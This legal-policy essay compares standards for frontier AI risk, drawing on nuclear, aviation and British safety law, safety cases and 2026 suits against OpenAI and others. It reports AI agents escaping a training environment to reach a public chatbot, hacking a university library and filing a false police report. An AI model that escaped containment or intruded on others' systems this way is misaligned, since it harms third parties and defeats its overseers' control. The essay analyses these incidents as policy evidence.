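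If a developer can withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble, releasing it may be a sensible way to learn about its dangers. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion of benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault. A further test would cost $100 million, including the cost of delay, and would have a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The table shows the expected value of each choice, depending on how much damage the fault would do before the developer could stop it.

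| Possible damage | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, because the developer cannot withdraw the model | $4 billion | About $4.5 billion |
| $50 billion, because the developer can withdraw it quickly | About $4.95 billion | About $4.88 billion |

The test is worth $500 million more than it costs if the developer can't withdraw the model, but isn't worth its cost if the developer can. This premise is therefore true of only some releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't get every copy back. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but withdrawal comes too late if the model has already helped someone make a weapon or copied itself elsewhere.

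The ability to correct an error also does little good if nobody uses it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the aviation regulator estimated that the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing could have asked airlines to stop flying the aircraft until then but didn't, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. A developer that defends a release by saying it could have withdrawn the model should have to show that someone was watching for trouble and had the authority to act.

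### More than one reasonable answer

A court can examine a developer's decision closely without having to find a single correct one. Eisenberg contrasts driving, where usually only one decision is reasonable in the circumstances, with business, where several often are. The data cap is more like driving because it is a familiar precaution with a known cost, so a court has little reason to defer to a developer that left it out. Whether to release a model is more like a business decision, because careful people can weigh uncertain dangers and benefits differently.

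That uncertainty is a good reason for a jury to accept a range of answers, but the jury should still examine the developer's reasons for choosing one. The directors who preferred the chief scientist's estimate should have to explain why they rejected the safety team's. If the team had used results from an outdated version of the model, the directors' choice might have been reasonable even though a catastrophe followed. If their only reason was that a competitor was about to launch, the minutes of a long and careful meeting should not count in their favour.

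## Requiring safety to be shown before a model is built or released

A jury can examine a developer's reasons closely, but only after the harm has happened, which is too late for the victims of a catastrophe. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and British workplaces intervene earlier. They can also require a precaution that costs more than the expected harm it would prevent, which the Hand formula would not require.

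### Adequate protection in nuclear power

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if the plant will give the public "adequate protection". The Commission decides what this requires and has never defined it numerically.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a campaign group challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1985 rule on backfits, which are changes the Commission orders at plants it has already licensed. The rule allowed a backfit only if it would substantially improve safety and the improvement justified the cost. A federal appeals court struck the rule down, holding that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it makes a plant provide that protection. The Commission may consider cost only when it decides whether to order improvements beyond that level. The Commission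 rewrote the rule accordingly, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

If a plant needs a $300 million repair to reach adequate protection, the owner must pay for it or shut the plant, even if the repair would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. But the Commission can decide the same repair is not worth the money if the plant already provides adequate protection.

The court acknowledged that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. Cost may influence the required level without anyone admitting it, because officials have a reason to call the present level adequate if they know that a stricter one would close half the country's reactors. The Commission adopted numerical goals in 1986, but only as guidance. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a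 year.

### One in a billion flight hours

American rules for large airliners require that a catastrophic failure, usually one that would destroy the aircraft and kill people aboard, be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, "extremely improbable" means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

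(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No manufacturer can confirm such a low rate by test flying, because being 95% confident would take about 3 billion flight hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of components. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

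This method does not work for software, which does not wear out at a known rate. Regulators therefore require stricter design and checking for software whose failure would be more serious, so much depends on how a failure is classified. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the ban on single faults did not stop it from relying on one sensor.

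### Gross disproportion in British law

*Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. A statute required the mine's owner to secure the road unless this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if it showed that the risk was insignificant by comparison, with a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Coal Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

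Unlike the Hand formula, the test can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth, and it requires an owner who wants to skip a precaution to prove that it costs far too much.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a similar duty on most employers to protect their workers and the public. Regulators describe this as reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Breaching the duty is a crime, but an injured person cannot sue for the breach and must usually sue for negligence instead.

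No statute defines how much disproportion is gross. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the main British regulator, cites evidence from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant suggesting that costs could reach about twice the benefits for low risks to the public, three times for risks to workers and ten times for high risks to the public. In *Baker v. Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court criticised the test as an unjustified addition to the words "reasonably practicable".

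The Executive also sets upper limits on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it said the risk of an accident killing at least 50 people should count as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Some AI statutes use a similar death toll as a threshold.

### A $200 million precaution under each rule

Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and would lower the chance that a new model causes a $1 trillion loss from 15 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. It would reduce expected harm by $50 million.

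| Rule | Most the developer must spend | Does the rule require the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $50 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, at twice the benefit | $100 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, at three times the benefit | $150 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, at ten times the benefit | $500 million | Yes |
| Maximum permitted risk of 12 in 100,000 | Whatever it takes to reach the limit | Yes, unless the developer finds a cheaper way or withholds the model |

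The last rule works like adequate protection, so its effect depends on the limit. If the limit were 20 in 100,000, the developer could leave out the precaution, because the model would comply without it. If the limit were 5 in 100,000, the developer could not release the model even with the precaution.

### Keating's argument for feasible precaution

In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), the law professor Gregory Keating argues that death and devastating injury differ in kind from ordinary losses, because they can end a person's chance to lead a life of their own and money cannot restore it. When an activity creates a significant risk of such harm, he thinks those who run it should take every feasible precaution, even beyond the efficient level. A precaution is feasible if it is technically possible and the activity can still flourish despite the cost.

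Congress has sometimes adopted this standard. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), cotton companies wanted the federal workplace safety agency to weigh the costs of its dust limit against the benefits. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to, because the statute required it to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible".

Keating's argument is partly about fairness. At $10 million per life, the $50 million of expected harm in the example is equivalent to five deaths. If the developer has 100 million customers, the $200 million precaution would cost each of them $2. Keating would compare one customer's $2 with one victim's life, rather than let the combined $200 million outweigh the five deaths.

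Economists reply that the total cost matters because the money could do more good elsewhere. If other safety measures save one life for every $10 million, the same $200 million could save 20 people instead of five. Keating's comparison leaves out those 20 people, who also have only one life each. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner add in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that feasibility depends on an industry's finances, which have little to do with the danger. A profitable developer would have to buy a precaution that a struggling competitor could leave out, even if their models were equally dangerous.

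The efficiency reply is strongest for a government with a fixed safety budget that can choose where to spend it. It is weaker for a developer, because a developer that saves $200 million by leaving out a precaution has no duty to spend the money on saving anyone else. The chemical plant's neighbours may also get nothing from the model that endangers them. Keating's argument is weaker when a precaution would lead to deaths as well as cost money. If the precaution delayed a model that would help doctors save ten patients, people would face devastating losses with or without it.

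A feasibility standard can also require too little. If every feasible precaution still left a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, the developer could go ahead under Keating's standard, because the only way to reduce the risk further would be to give up the activity. A regulator applying something like an adequate protection standard could refuse permission. Weil's worry that state-of-the-art safeguards may not be enough is therefore a reason to prefer setting a maximum allowed risk over requiring developers to do everything feasible.

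### Standards without an operating record

Numerical limits are hard to apply to frontier models because nobody can estimate their failure rates from long experience. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of an accident killing 50 people was below the British limit of 1 in 5,000, a developer would need about 15,000 years of operation without such an accident. Five developers working in parallel would need 3,000 years, even if their models never changed.

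Engineers can calculate a risk without waiting for accidents, but the history of nuclear power is a reason to treat such calculations with caution. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Since then, cores have melted in five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is about five times the estimated rate. This does not prove the estimate wrong, because the study analysed only two American plants and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. The gap is still relevant to frontier models, because reactor engineers knew far more about pumps and valves than anyone knows about the inside of a model.

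The aviation ban on single faults could work better than the one-in-a-billion target. An inspector can often tell whether one stolen password or one faulty software service would disable every safeguard, without estimating how likely that is. The inspector would still miss shared weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

The British burden of proof could also be useful. In the earlier example of two equally convincing experts who disagreed about a $40 million delay, the developer would win a negligence case. Under *Edwards*, it would have to delay, because it would have to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and an equally convincing expert would not be enough to prove that.

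That makes the test attractive when a mistaken release would be irreversible. But a developer that had to disprove every imaginable danger could never release a model, even one that would save lives. A sensible version of the test would require some evidence of the danger, such as a failed containment test or a measured ability to help attackers, before making the developer prove that a precaution was not worthwhile.

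### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example by allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.

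They prefer risk thresholds in principle because risk is what people ultimately care about, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions alone. They recommend that developers choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to set capability thresholds, which would guide most decisions. Direct risk estimates could inform, but not determine, the most important decisions.

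This is a reasonable compromise, but a capability threshold can rest on an unstated guess about risk. Suppose a developer decides to strengthen safeguards once a model helps novices complete half the steps in making a weapon. Even if the test result is precise, the choice of half rather than a third depends on how many people would try to make the weapon and how hard the remaining steps are. If the developer publishes its reasons for the threshold, outsiders can at least challenge them.

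At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The promise resembles adequate protection because it does not depend on cost, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no regulator enforces them. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy showed how competition can weaken such a promise.

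The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a more formal version. Developers that sign it agree to define acceptable risk in advance, include a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the European Commission can use the Code when it enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission can review the criteria each developer writes, but the Code doesn't set a common limit on risk.

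### A safety case before training

Instead of setting a number, a regulator could require a safety case, the structured argument that the Nimrod inquiry found so badly done. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer might use:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- controls would stop it even if it tried;
- it is able to cause a catastrophe but would behave safely;
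- trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Developers normally treat a safety case as a requirement for release. Sam Altman endorsed requiring one before training when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, he wanted OpenAI to start training a model only after making "an extremely strong case" that people would keep control of it.

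His test appears stricter than the "reasonable assurance" in early versions of California's SB 1047, but it covers only whether humans can control the model. The stolen model in the first chemical plant example did what its human operators wanted, so even a perfect argument that humans could control it would not have addressed that danger. A developer would need a separate argument about theft and misuse.

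The requirement would apply before training because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. Two days after Altman's speech, OpenAI announced that training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools remained paused. According to Tom's Hardware, an agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training environment.

A developer making a safety case before training cannot prove that the model will be unable to do something dangerous, because models sometimes gain abilities their developers did not expect. The developer is more likely to be able to show that the training environment would contain even a model much stronger than expected, because it can first have people and existing models attack that environment. It could also divide training into stages, update the safety case at each one, and stop if the model were already more capable at the first stage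 than the case had assumed.

In his reported remarks, Altman does not say who would judge the case. OpenAI promised to end the pause only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, which leaves the judgement to the company. Some of its own leaders doubt its present work is enough. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, wrote that he did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

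### Florida's motion against OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent third-party guardrails and approval. The injunction would apply until the trial ends.

The order would also require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its dangers each time they log in, and prevent the chatbot from referring to itself in the first person.

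The motion is part of the suit that Uthmeier filed in June against five OpenAI companies and Altman. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with public health or safety, but he seeks the injunction under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to WPTV, he argues that the state need only show that it will probably win under the Act. A private claimant would ordinarily also have to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

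Uthmeier's evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of an Australian government website containing private healthcare information. WPTV reports that the breach happened in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and Australia heard about it on 10 September. Uthmeier also cites the developers' own requests for regulation. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

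OpenAI has said publicly that it has already paused training its most capable models, and that states should adopt rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". It tried to move Florida's suit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. In the private suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and it could raise the same defence to Florida's product claims.

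The voluntary pause helps OpenAI argue that an emergency order is unnecessary. But OpenAI can end the pause at any time, so the state still has reason to want outside approval.

Uthmeier's bigger problem is that the order he wants doesn't match his legal theory. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, a judge can order it to correct its advertising or warn its users. Stopping the development of new models would not correct a misleading statement about an existing one. Uthmeier could answer that the Act also covers unfair practices and that exposing the public to uncontrolled agents is unfair, but that is a much less familiar use of a consumer protection law.

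The order's geographical reach is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware notes that an injunction under the Act is "effective throughout the state" and doubts that it could control development elsewhere. A ban on ChatGPT for minors in Florida would fit that limit far better than a ban on training a model in another state.

The demand about first-person language may also raise a constitutional objection, because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance. The question is open, since the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. An order about network security during training would probably be easier to defend, because it would regulate what a company does rather than what its model writes.

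The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

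The states mainly argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that it designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Nebraska's complaint also cites the state's law on age-appropriate online design.

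The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

That demand would reverse the burden of proof, much as *Edwards* does, but without an exception for disproportionate cost. It also needs to define "self-improving". If the term covered any model that writes part of its successor's code, the order could apply to routine programming assistance. If the term covered only models that redesign themselves without human approval, OpenAI could avoid the order by having an employee approve each change without reading it. No accepted test shows that a model is aligned with human values, so even a careful developer might be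 unable to comply.

The link between the alleged injuries and this demand is weak. A teenager whom ChatGPT encouraged to harm himself has a complaint about an existing chatbot, and a judge could order better protections for teenagers without ruling on self-improvement. The states will need separate evidence that self-improvement is dangerous. Eight judges could also reach different conclusions, and OpenAI can set different age limits in Idaho and Iowa more easily than it can train a separate version of a model for each state.

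OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It responded to the claims about children but not to the proposed limit on self-improving models. No court appears to have ruled on the states' demands by early December.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors on 12 November 2026. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News. Because the suit names five companies, it partly avoids OpenAI's objection to rules for a single company.

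The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce other laws, and the nonprofits say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites attempts by AI agents to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It also alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

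Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, though staff time spent on the lawsuit does not count. The nonprofits will therefore need to document the work they would otherwise have done.

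The companies had announced no defence when the suit was filed. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond. They are likely to argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to settle a complex question of economic policy or take over an agency's work. An order halting five of the world's leading AI companies is an obvious candidate for refusal. The plaintiffs can answer that no agency currently licenses frontier models, so a judge would not be taking over an agency's work.

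The requested order could also block safety improvements. If a developer trained a model that was harder to trick into helping criminals, a ban on new models would leave the public using the older one. An exception for safer models would solve this only if someone could decide which models qualified, which is the question a safety case is meant to answer.

The suit was less than a month old in early December, and no ruling on the requested order appears to have been issued.

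### Injunctions against harm that has not happened

Courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before anyone is injured. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site and remove the waste, although the state had licensed the site. The site lay over an old coal mine, and experts had testified that the ground was likely to subside and release the chemicals. The court held that it did not have to wait for a highly probable disaster to happen. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but would have accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was severe.

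Ryan's approach would help the nonprofits because they cannot show that human extinction is highly probable. But if severity can make up for any lack of probability, a claimant who describes a terrible enough outcome could stop almost anything. In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010, an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed, because a speculative fear did not give the remaining claimant the right to sue.

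The AI suits have better evidence than the accelerator litigation did. Physicists at the accelerator had published studies concluding that it was safe, while the leaders of several AI developers say their work could be catastrophic. AI agents have also broken into other people's systems. Those incidents make further intrusions likely, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular new model will cause mass deaths.

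A judge could therefore justify a narrow order more easily than a halt to all development. For example, the judge could forbid a developer to run hacking tests until an independent engineer had checked that no single failure would let the agents reach the internet. The earlier escapes would show why the barrier was needed, its cost could be estimated, and a court-appointed monitor could inspect it. Such an order would not settle how much risk of a far larger disaster the public should accept. A licensing agency with its own engineers could answer that question more consistently than courts hearing separate suits.
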